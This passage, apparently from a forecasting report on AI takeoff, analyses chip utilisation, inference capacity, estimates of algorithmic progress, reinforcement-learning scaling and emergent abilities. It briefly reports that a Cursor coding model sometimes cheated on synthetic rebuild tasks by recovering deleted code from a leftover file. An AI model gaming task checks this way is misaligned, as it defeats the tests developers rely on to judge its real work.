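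Writing text for a single user falls far short of that. Each 16-bit parameter takes up 2 bytes, and the chip does only 2 FLOP with each one before needing the next. The intensity is therefore 1 FLOP per byte, so the H100 reaches at most 3.35 teraFLOP/s, about 0.3 percent of its peak.

Training does much better because it processes thousands of tokens together. Multiplying two n by n tables of numbers takes about 2n³ FLOP and moves 3n² numbers of 2 bytes each, which gives an intensity of n ÷ 3 FLOP per byte. Tables about 900 numbers wide pass the ridge point, and those in a large model are wider. Other steps of training, such as rescaling each layer's output, do very little arithmetic per byte, so the multiplication circuits are mostly idle during those steps.

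To run at full speed, newer chips need to do more arithmetic for each number they fetch from memory. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers needs about 590 FLOP per number, and a GB300 working with 4-bit numbers needs about 940. Rubin's much faster memory lowers this to about 800 in training.

A model's dimensions can also leave some of a chip's circuits doing useless work. Google's recent TPUs multiply numbers in grids of 256 by 256, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B uses blocks only 64 wide in part of its calculations, so a TPU fills the rest of the grid with zeros. Google Cloud therefore warns against judging a chip by how it runs a model designed for different hardware.

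A large model also has to be spread over many chips, which then spend time exchanging data. A model with 405 billion 16-bit parameters needs 810 gigabytes for the parameters alone, ten times the memory of an H100. Chips that share a layer must combine their results before the next layer can start, and groups of chips working on different text must regularly average their proposed changes to the parameters. Data moves more slowly over longer distances. A GB300 reads its own memory at 8 TB/s, sends data to other chips in its rack at 0.9 TB/s and reaches the rest of the data centre at 0.1 TB/s. Good software sends data while the chip is calculating something else, so communication adds time only when it takes longer than the calculation.

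Pipeline idling is a separate loss. Developers often divide a model's layers into consecutive stages and put each stage on different chips. The last stage has nothing to do until the first batch of text has gone through all the others, and the first stage runs out of work before the last has finished. With p stages and m batches, the idle share of the time is

(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1).

With 16 pipeline stages and 64 batches, chips sit idle for 15 ÷ 79, or 19 percent, of the time. With 256 batches, the idle share falls to under 6 percent, but a developer can't keep adding batches without changing how well the model learns.

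Chips also repeat some calculations during training. Adjusting the parameters requires intermediate results from the model's first pass over the text. Storing all of these would take too much memory, so developers often discard many of them and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole first pass adds 2 FLOP to the usual 6 for each parameter and token. MFU leaves out this extra work, so chips that repeat the whole pass and run at 53 percent of their peak have an MFU of 40 percent.

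Failures stop the whole training run. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s in 2024 and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. After each one, the run had to restart from its last saved state. Training still made progress more than 90 percent of the time. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 200,000 chips would stop about every 15 minutes, so larger runs need much quicker recovery. Google claims that the TPU 8t spends 97 percent of its time on productive training, according to Corsummit, a technology site. If so, Google no longer loses much training time to failures.

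Together, these losses can take away more than half of the rated speed even if each one is modest. Suppose the circuits average 75 percent of their peak speed, communication leaves 85 percent of that, pipeline idling leaves 90 percent of the remainder, and recomputation leaves 80 percent of what is left. Multiplying these invented figures gives an MFU of 46 percent. If the run is also down 7 percent of the time, the developer gets 43 percent of the rated speed.

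### Reported utilisation

For that Llama 3 run, Meta reported an MFU of 43 percent on 8,192 chips, 41 percent on 16,384, and 38 percent when training on much longer texts. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, has since reported more than 50 percent on chips of the H100's generation and says that public benchmarks usually show 35 to 45 percent. Badly tuned systems can have an MFU as low as 10 to 20 percent.

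A developer can use its chips well and still have low utilisation. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters in use for each one. Training took about 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s, an export version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed. Each chip therefore averaged about 343 teraFLOP/s, which is 35 percent of its 16-bit rating but only 17 percent of its 8-bit rating. The 17 percent figure is fairer because DeepSeek did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers. The company still had good reason to use them, since shorter numbers can make training faster even when utilisation falls.

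Rubin could repeat this pattern on a larger scale. A developer that achieved 40 percent of Rubin's 16-bit rating would get 1.6 petaFLOP/s per chip, while one that achieved only 10 percent of its 4-bit training rating would get more than twice as much. Utilisation figures for different generations are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same number format.

The leading companies rarely publish figures for training on the newest chips. The evidence for inference is better because outsiders can run tests themselves.

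### Running a finished model

Inference has two phases with different bottlenecks. The chips first process the user's whole input at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. They then generate the answer one token at a time. For each new token, they must fetch the model's parameters from memory again, along with the KV cache, which holds stored results from processing the text so far. Memory usually limits the speed of this second phase.

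*Is a compute crunch coming?* models both phases for a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Epoch AI assumes that each phase takes as long as the slower of its arithmetic and its memory traffic. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes in 4-bit form, and the rack can read them in 0.87 milliseconds. Reading them for a 1,000-token answer therefore takes about 870 milliseconds, however many users the rack serves at once.

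Adding users spreads the fixed 870 milliseconds of memory traffic more widely. If each user sends 8,000 tokens, each one adds about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic and 0.5 milliseconds of memory traffic. If the software overlaps the two kinds of work, a full round with B users takes 1.5B or 870 + 0.5B milliseconds, whichever is longer. The two are equal at about 870 users, above which arithmetic replaces memory as the bottleneck. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, this change comes at only 130 users.

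Epoch AI then compared the model's predictions with 111 test runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips. The predictions fit best with the chips reaching 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections reduced the estimate for one rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second.

The 65 percent isn't directly comparable with an MFU of 40 percent in training, because it describes the chips' speed only while arithmetic is the bottleneck, whereas MFU is an average over all the work. The 30 percent also includes delays in sending data between chips, which Epoch AI did not model separately, so the figure for memory alone may be higher.

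Even measured speed depends on how many requests a system handles at once. On November 23, 2026, MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, published results for a Rubin system. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that the system produced nearly 49,000 tokens a second with 1,536 simultaneous requests. Each user received about 32 tokens a second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five simultaneous requests, each user received 161 tokens a second, but the total fell to 804. A company that needs AI agents to finish quickly therefore has to accept far less total output from the same chips.

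Epoch AI published its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to deal with some of these problems. The index compares chips by their memory and the links between chips, as well as by their FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). On the agent workloads it models, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, according to Nexithon Technologies. The GB300's 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. The index also gives a GB300 in a 72-chip rack 1.9 times the capacity of the same silicon in an 8-chip server.

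Memory size probably explains much of the 25-fold difference. Suppose a model's parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A server with 8 H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 17.5 gigabytes per chip for users' KV caches. A rack of 72 GB300s has about 20,000 gigabytes, which leaves around 270 gigabytes per chip, or 15 times as much. Agents work with very long texts and need large caches, so the extra memory lets the rack serve many more of them each time it reads the parameters.

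Direct tests show even bigger differences under favourable conditions. Patel and colleagues found that a GB300 produced up to 65 times as many tokens as an H100 when both used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times as many when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers. The switch from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers therefore contributed only a factor of about 1.5.

These differences affect estimates of the world's computing power, which analysts often give in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a given set of chips. A GB300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed, but as 25 by its ability to run agents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that over that year the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of 8-bit capacity could therefore run almost 80 percent more agent work than a year earlier. Some of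 this was a one-time gain from the move to 72-chip racks, so the gap between the two growth rates may not last.

### Could better use of chips cause a jump?

Raising utilisation from 40 to 100 percent would allow a training run 2.5 times as large on the same chips. Since training compute doubles every 5.2 months, that equals about seven months of growth. Perfect utilisation is out of reach because some communication and low-intensity work will always remain. A rise from 40 to 60 percent would be more realistic and would equal three months of growth.

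Changing the number format could add more. If a developer training on GB300s with 8-bit numbers found a way to use 4-bit numbers without harming the model, the chips' rated speed would triple. Combined with a rise in utilisation from 40 to 60 percent, this would multiply usable speed by 4.5, equivalent to a little over 11 months of growth. The increase would be noticeable but far too small to be a discontinuity, and the developer could make it only once.

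Inference has more room for improvement, and some gains have come quickly. Patel and colleagues report that AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, nearly doubled its newest chip's output on one model in less than two months by improving the software. The Decoder reports that Nvidia also doubled output on unchanged hardware. Nexithon Technologies describes tests with coding agents in which WEKA and Nebius, two companies that sell AI infrastructure, gave a server with 8 Blackwell chips extra storage for KV caches. The server then produced 3.7 times as many tokens because it no longer had to reprocess the same text.

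Gains from better software shrink as the software matures. Patel and colleagues saw no improvement over four months on one H200 setup, which was already close to its theoretical limit. If Epoch AI's calibration is typical, perfect software could multiply inference output by about 1.5 where arithmetic is the bottleneck and by about 3.3 where memory is.

An AI system that was very good at writing low-level software might achieve much of this within days, and companies could install the result on millions of chips without waiting for new factories or power stations. The number of AI copies they could run might then double or triple almost overnight. A gain of that size would matter in a takeoff already under way, but it is too small to cause one alone. Larger gains on the same chips would have to come from algorithms that need fewer operations.

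## How much do better algorithms add to raw compute?

GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, took about the same amount of compute to train, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The improvement comes from better model design, training methods and choice of training data. Researchers measure such improvements by tracking how much training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. If that amount falls from 10^24 FLOP to 2.5 × 10^23 in a year, algorithmic progress that year was a factor of 4.

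Anson Ho uses the gpt-oss-20b example in his Epoch AI review, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The scores of OpenAI's earlier models give a rough estimate of how much compute the old methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. By that estimate, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year between the two models. Two models are a small sample, though, and most estimates use many more.

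### The estimate of 3 times a year

The best-known figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of how well a model predicts the next token in a text. They started from a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error L to its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

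L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β.

E is the error that would remain however large the model and its dataset became, and the other letters are constants. They then made each parameter and each token count for more the later a model came out, and estimated how much more from the data. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, the gains in parameters and tokens multiply to give the reduction in compute needed to reach a given error.

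The compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3, and people usually round it to 3. The result depends on the exact formula. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten best of the roughly 90 formulas they tried, the median hardly changed, but the interval widened to 1.5–17.6 months.

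The trend implies that algorithmic improvements from 2014 to 2023 were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. But Ho and colleagues note that they never directly observed even a 10,000-fold reduction in compute between models in their data. Developers also adopted better methods and bigger training runs at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

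### Why newer estimates are higher

Ho's best guess is now that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 10 a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He says in the review that his numbers might change from day to day.

Two newer studies produced higher figures than his 2024 paper. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the results of many tests on a single scale to compare models that never took the same test. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, fits a separate line for each level of ability through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The 60 in its title comes from one way of averaging the lines, while the median line gives 16× per year.

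| Source | Software gain per year | Uncertainty range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times | 1.5 to 64, as recalculated in Ho's review | Prediction error |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 2 to 50 | Scores on many benchmarks |
| MIRI | 16 times | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 | Least compute for a given score |
| Ho's review | 10 times | 2 to 50 | Judgement from all the evidence |

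Fitting lines to a few models can give badly wrong growth rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models would imply a saving of more than 200 million-fold (5^12) in a year. The statistical approach can also mislead, since it assumes that every developer has equally good software at any given date. Ho reports an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

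Catching up to existing models is also easier than reaching a new level of ability, because a developer can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with only 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation doesn't reduce compute this much when a developer trains a model better than any teacher it has, so estimates based on distilled models probably overstate how much software helps at the frontier, where a takeoff would happen.

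### How much of the gain is better data?

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho thinks better data explains much of the gain, an argument he takes from Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers used to train on nearly raw web pages. They now filter text heavily and use other models to write much of it, tailored to the tasks they want the new model to do well.

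In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment called *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with combinations of the two, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 compared with the 2019 data, while the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. With both changes, efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years.

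Data quality may matter less for a large model, which has the capacity to learn from both mediocre and good text. Patel and Han also point out that many model improvements mainly keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that doesn't appear at 10^19 FLOP. And most of the text collections they tested were selected from the same archive of the web, so developers can't keep getting gains from better selection indefinitely.

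### Gains that appear only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold saving with ablation experiments. They removed individual components of small models, or replaced them with older versions, and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the innovations tested cut compute by less than a factor of 2 each. All of them together cut it by a factor of 7.9, though multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7. Even with generous allowances for untested innovations, such as better data, the total came to about 76.

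They found a likely explanation for the gap when they varied the size of the models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out in 2017 and replaced an older design called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. Both designs improve with more compute C, but at different rates. If the reducible part of the error is a × C^(−p) for the LSTM and b × C^(−q) for the transformer, then an LSTM can match a transformer only by using compute proportional to C^(q/p). The saving from switching to transformers is therefore proportional to

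C^(q/p − 1).

The saving is the same at every scale if q and p are equal, and grows with compute if q is larger. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Transformers with and without the refinements made after 2017 improved at almost the same rate, so those refinements saved a roughly constant factor of compute.

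Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023:

| Change | Saving at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| All other innovations counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The second row covers a change in advice about how to spend a larger compute budget. Researchers in 2020 recommended putting most of it into a bigger model, but a 2022 paper showed that the training data should grow just as fast as the model. Following the 2020 advice becomes more wasteful as training runs get larger. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88 percent of the total.

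The total equals 2.1 times a year since 2012 and is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. It is also very uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. A small error in either slope would change the figure of 352 considerably. LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning, since few researchers have tried to scale them up. An earlier study of speech models found the same difference in slope, which makes the general finding more believable than the exact figure.

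If most gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the model used for comparison. Suppose developers train the same kind of modern transformer every year with steadily more compute and invent nothing new. Their efficiency would appear to grow 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with a plain transformer.

Whether software progress depends on the scale of compute matters for takeoff because forecasts often treat the two as independent. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and measured efficiency threefold, and compute growth then slows to twofold a year. Efficiency keeps growing threefold a year if software progress doesn't depend on scale, but if it depends entirely on scale, efficiency growth falls to about 1.6 times a year and stops when compute stops growing. In that case, a takeoff driven by software on a fixed stock of chips would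 need new ideas that work at the existing scale, whether people or AI systems find them.

Finding those ideas may take a lot of compute too. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good in small experiments but not in large ones. A method that seems useless in a small model can also become valuable in a large one.

Some evidence suggests that progress doesn't depend very strictly on scale. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, from 2025, is above 10^26. The largest new models may be exceptions, but it is hard to explain this much recent improvement by scale alone. Ho likewise thinks better data more likely explains why models improved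 in the year before his review, when training compute grew little.

### Reinforcement learning

A training total in FLOP doesn't show how the developer used the compute. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training, which includes RL.

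Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much extra pretraining compute would produce the same gain as reasoning training. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models and estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute to match o1, an early reasoning model, on a set of difficult science questions. Results for other models and tests ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of 10, although reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to the compute. The tests were mostly in maths and science and had clear answers, which suits reasoning models well.

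It is less clear how long reinforcement learning (RL) can keep producing such gains with little added compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares OpenAI's published charts and finds that raising a model's score from 20 to 80 percent on a mathematics competition takes about 100 times as much inference compute or 10,000 times as much RL compute. Scaling up RL was still worthwhile while it was a tiny part of training, because it added little to the total compute, but for Grok 4 it appears to have used as much compute as pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the compute for the whole training run by 5.5.

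Ord estimates that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute would take a million-fold increase in RL compute. Older studies suggest that 100 times as much training improves performance about as much as 1,000 times as much inference, and he assumes that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so six instead of three. Both steps are rough rules, so the estimate could be far off.

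Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's slopes come from very few data points and that RL methods are improving. In one study, a newer method raised scores more than twice as steeply as a standard one, but the study used much less compute than OpenAI did. If a developer could double the slope at large scale, Ord's factor of 10,000 would fall to 100.

Published scaling laws can't settle this yet. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that success rates follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the curve as

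R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B),

where R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model is halfway there, and B sets the steepness. That paper also fits a simpler law in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fit the data almost perfectly, and both predict maths scores reliably up to about twice the compute already used, with worse results for coding and planning. The two laws disagree sharply about what happens after a 1,000-fold increase, since only one has a ceiling.

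Counting FLOP also understates how much hardware RL uses. In a study of research spending, Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 5 to 20 percent for RL and 15 to 35 percent for pretraining, because in RL the model spends much of the time generating its attempts. The same number of FLOP may therefore take about twice as many chip-hours in RL as in pretraining.

### Synthetic data and longer thinking

Developers can improve a model by making new training material instead of training a larger model from scratch. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a coding model that kept the same pretrained base as its predecessor but trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one type of task, the model must rebuild a feature that another AI system deleted from a working program, and the program's tests check the result. The model sometimes cheated, for instance by recovering details of a deleted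 function from a leftover file. Cursor reports a substantial improvement, but it also changed other parts of the training, so it's unclear how large a pretraining run the extra tasks replaced.

Inference compute can substitute for training compute, but it is needed again for every answer. In the Claude models that Epoch AI compared, roughly half the gain from reasoning came from training and half from thinking for longer, which made outputs 10 to 20 times as long. A company can therefore get stronger performance without a larger training run, but it can run fewer copies of the model on the same chips.

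The cost of reaching a given level of performance tends to fall quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 could do the same with 5 million. Each token cost more, so the price fell only about threefold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition, it attributes a factor of about 3 per year to better algorithms.

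### Can the growth rates be multiplied?

Compute growth of 5 times a year and algorithmic progress of 3 times a year give growth in effective compute of

5 × 3 = 15 times a year,

or a doubling about every three months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 4.5 for compute and 3 for algorithms, then adds another factor of 3 for post-training. The product is about 40, which the paper gives as more than 30. Over three years, growth of 15 times a year compounds to about 3,400-fold and growth of 40 times a year to 64,000-fold, so the third factor makes a large difference.

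The factor of 3 for post-training has little support, because it comes from an informal estimate by Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. Some newer estimates of software progress already include part of the gain from post-training, so multiplying them by 3 would count that part twice. Ho's estimate of 10 times a year is meant to include the whole gain, and multiplying it by compute growth of 5 times a year gives 50 times a year. Part of the post-training gain also comes from models thinking for longer, which uses more inference compute rather than reducing the compute needed for training.

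Savings from separate improvements also tend to shrink when developers combine them. Gundlach and colleagues found this in ablation experiments. Patel and Han found it too, as their factors of 12 for data and 3.7 for models would multiply to 44, three times the joint gain they measured. The historical rate of algorithmic progress, 3 times a year, comes from a period of rapid compute growth and may not hold if that growth slows. Multiplying it by compute growth of 5 times a year gives 15 times a year, a reasonable central figure for the recent past, but a forecast that changes the rate of compute growth should not keep the algorithmic rate fixed.

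When effective compute grows 15 times a year, a single discovery would have to be enormous to produce a discontinuity. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said leading companies often find improvements worth a factor of 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. A tenfold improvement is worth about ten months of growth at that rate. Estimates of the transformer's advantage when it was new range from about 7-fold to 77-fold, which would be worth between nine and nineteen months today. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of its eventual advantage came later, as developers trained larger models.

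## Does more compute bring sudden jumps in ability or steady gains?

Each tenfold gain in effective compute reduces a model's prediction error by a small and very regular amount. The model's abilities improve less regularly, and researchers have argued since 2022 about whether some abilities appear suddenly as models grow.

### What ten times the compute buys

The standard scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models at Google's AI company DeepMind, varying the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, and fitted this formula to the results:

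L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28.

L is the prediction error, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The 1.69 always remains because no model can predict text perfectly. Adding compute shrinks only the other two terms, which make up the reducible error. Researchers call the formula the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team built to test its advice. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

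The value of extra compute follows from choosing N and D well. Training compute C is about 6 × N × D, so on a fixed budget a larger model means less data. The best choice is the point where trading a little of one for the other no longer lowers the error, which happens when

0.34 × 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 = 0.28 × 410.7 ÷ D^0.28.

The two terms therefore stay in a fixed ratio and shrink together as the budget grows. Solving for N and D shows that the reducible error is proportional to C raised to the power

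−(0.34 × 0.28) ÷ (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ −0.154.

Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70, a fall of 30 percent.

Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, found a mistake in the constants. They recovered the data from a chart in the original paper and showed that the published formula fitted it poorly. The published uncertainty ranges were also far too narrow: ranges that tight would have required about 600,000 training runs. Their own fit is

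L = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2085 ÷ D^0.366,

which makes the exponent −0.178, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by 34 percent. The correction matters for deciding how much data to use, but it hardly changes the return on compute.

For the best balance of parameters and data, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a formula that depends on compute alone:

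L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

Raising compute a thousandfold, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, lowers the error from 1.90 to 1.77. The typical probability of the right next token rises only from about 15 to 17 percent, but the difference multiplies with each token. The larger model would give a typical passage of 100 tokens more than 600,000 times the probability that the smaller one would.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson conclude that the lead a developer gains by outspending everyone else eventually shrinks. Under their assumptions, a developer whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year achieves lower prediction error than one with a fixed budget, but the gap peaks after a little over three years and then narrows, because both benefit from better chips and algorithms while the returns to compute diminish. They acknowledge that the argument assumes models learn from a fixed body of human text. It may not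 hold for models trained by reinforcement learning or on text written by other models, which can pick up skills that people never wrote down.

The formula has held up well over large increases in scale. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

### Why smooth error can hide abrupt changes in ability

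Prediction error is an average over every token, including many that hardly matter. Users usually want a complete piece of work, such as a program that runs or a proof without gaps. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson link error to benchmark scores with an S-shaped curve. For a task in which the model must get every step right, they raise the one-step score to the power of the number of steps.

A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes a ten-step task 11 percent of the time (0.8^10). At 95 percent per step it succeeds 60 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time. The user sees a tool that usually fails become one that usually works, although its reliability on each step rose by less than a quarter.

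How sudden this looks depends on how fast each step improves. Suppose, for example, that the failure rate per step starts at 20 percent and falls by 30 percent with every tenfold increase in compute, as the reducible error does. Success on the ten-step task then rises from 11 percent to 22, 36, 49 and 61 percent over four tenfold increases, which take almost six years if compute grows fivefold a year. Multiplying steps together therefore produces a jump only if reliability on the individual steps also improves quickly.

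### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected dozens of cases that looked like jumps. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3 models got almost no answers right on a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and accuracy then rose steeply. If abilities that matter for a takeoff behaved like this, a developer might train a model slightly larger than the last and find that it had an ability the last one lacked.

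Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mostly from how researchers mark the tests. Exact-match marking gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. If a model gets each of five tokens right with probability p, its score is p^5, which is 3 percent when p is 0.5 and 59 percent when p is 0.9. When Schaeffer and his colleagues re-marked GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with scale. They then added more test questions and found that the smaller models were doing better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two kinds of marking, both all-or-nothing. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition models by choosing a harsh enough measure.

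Their reply explains many of the curves, but it doesn't make the jumps unimportant. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant, so exact match may be the measure that matters. A finer measure offers warning because it can show progress while the all-or-nothing score is still zero. Wei and colleagues had already noted this possibility after seeing prediction error improve on some tasks in models that scored no better than chance.

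Later work suggests that scoring methods don't explain all sudden jumps. Du, Zeng, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models of different sizes by prediction error. On several tests of knowledge and mathematics, scores stayed at chance until the error fell below a certain level and then rose, even when the researchers used a measure that gives partial credit. Models with the same error scored about equally well, whatever their size.

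New abilities can sometimes be predicted, but often only a short time ahead. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace, Klein and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a particular task, which made the ability appear earlier. They used the size of that shift to predict when ordinary models would acquire the ability. In the best cases, they could predict this for models trained with up to four times as much compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that gives about ten months' notice.

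A sudden rise on one test also isn't a takeoff, because AI as a whole would jump only if many abilities passed their thresholds at nearly the same time.

### The record on many tests at once

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a way to look for such a jump. Epoch AI gives every model one number for ability and every benchmark one for difficulty, and fits them so that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty))),

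where s describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise. The units are arbitrary. As Globaia, a website that charts the index, explains, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the distance between models means anything.

Epoch AI finds that the record score rose 6 points a year among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, it has risen 14 points a year. The trend column below gives the value of the relevant straight line on each model's release date. Epoch AI fitted the lines to scores available on September 1, 2026, so they don't include data from the last two models.

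| Model | Released | ECI | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 123.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 131.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | about 165.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 |

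Progress sped up most, relative to the earlier rate, with the arrival of a new method. Between June and December 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning models raised the record by 12.7 points, or about two years' progress at 6 points a year. That jump was substantial, but it came in two steps three months apart and was far below the ten years' progress that would make it unusual in the history of technology. An older jump may have been about as large. GPT-4 scored 13 points more than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the trend starts with GPT-4, so it excludes that gap.

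The pace changed because better methods raised the ability gained from each tenfold increase in compute, not because compute grew faster. Training compute grows 5 times a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. The record rose by about 9 points over 17 months before reasoning models and by 20 points over the same length of time after them. A forecast that assumed the same gain from every tenfold increase would have been wrong by a factor of two.

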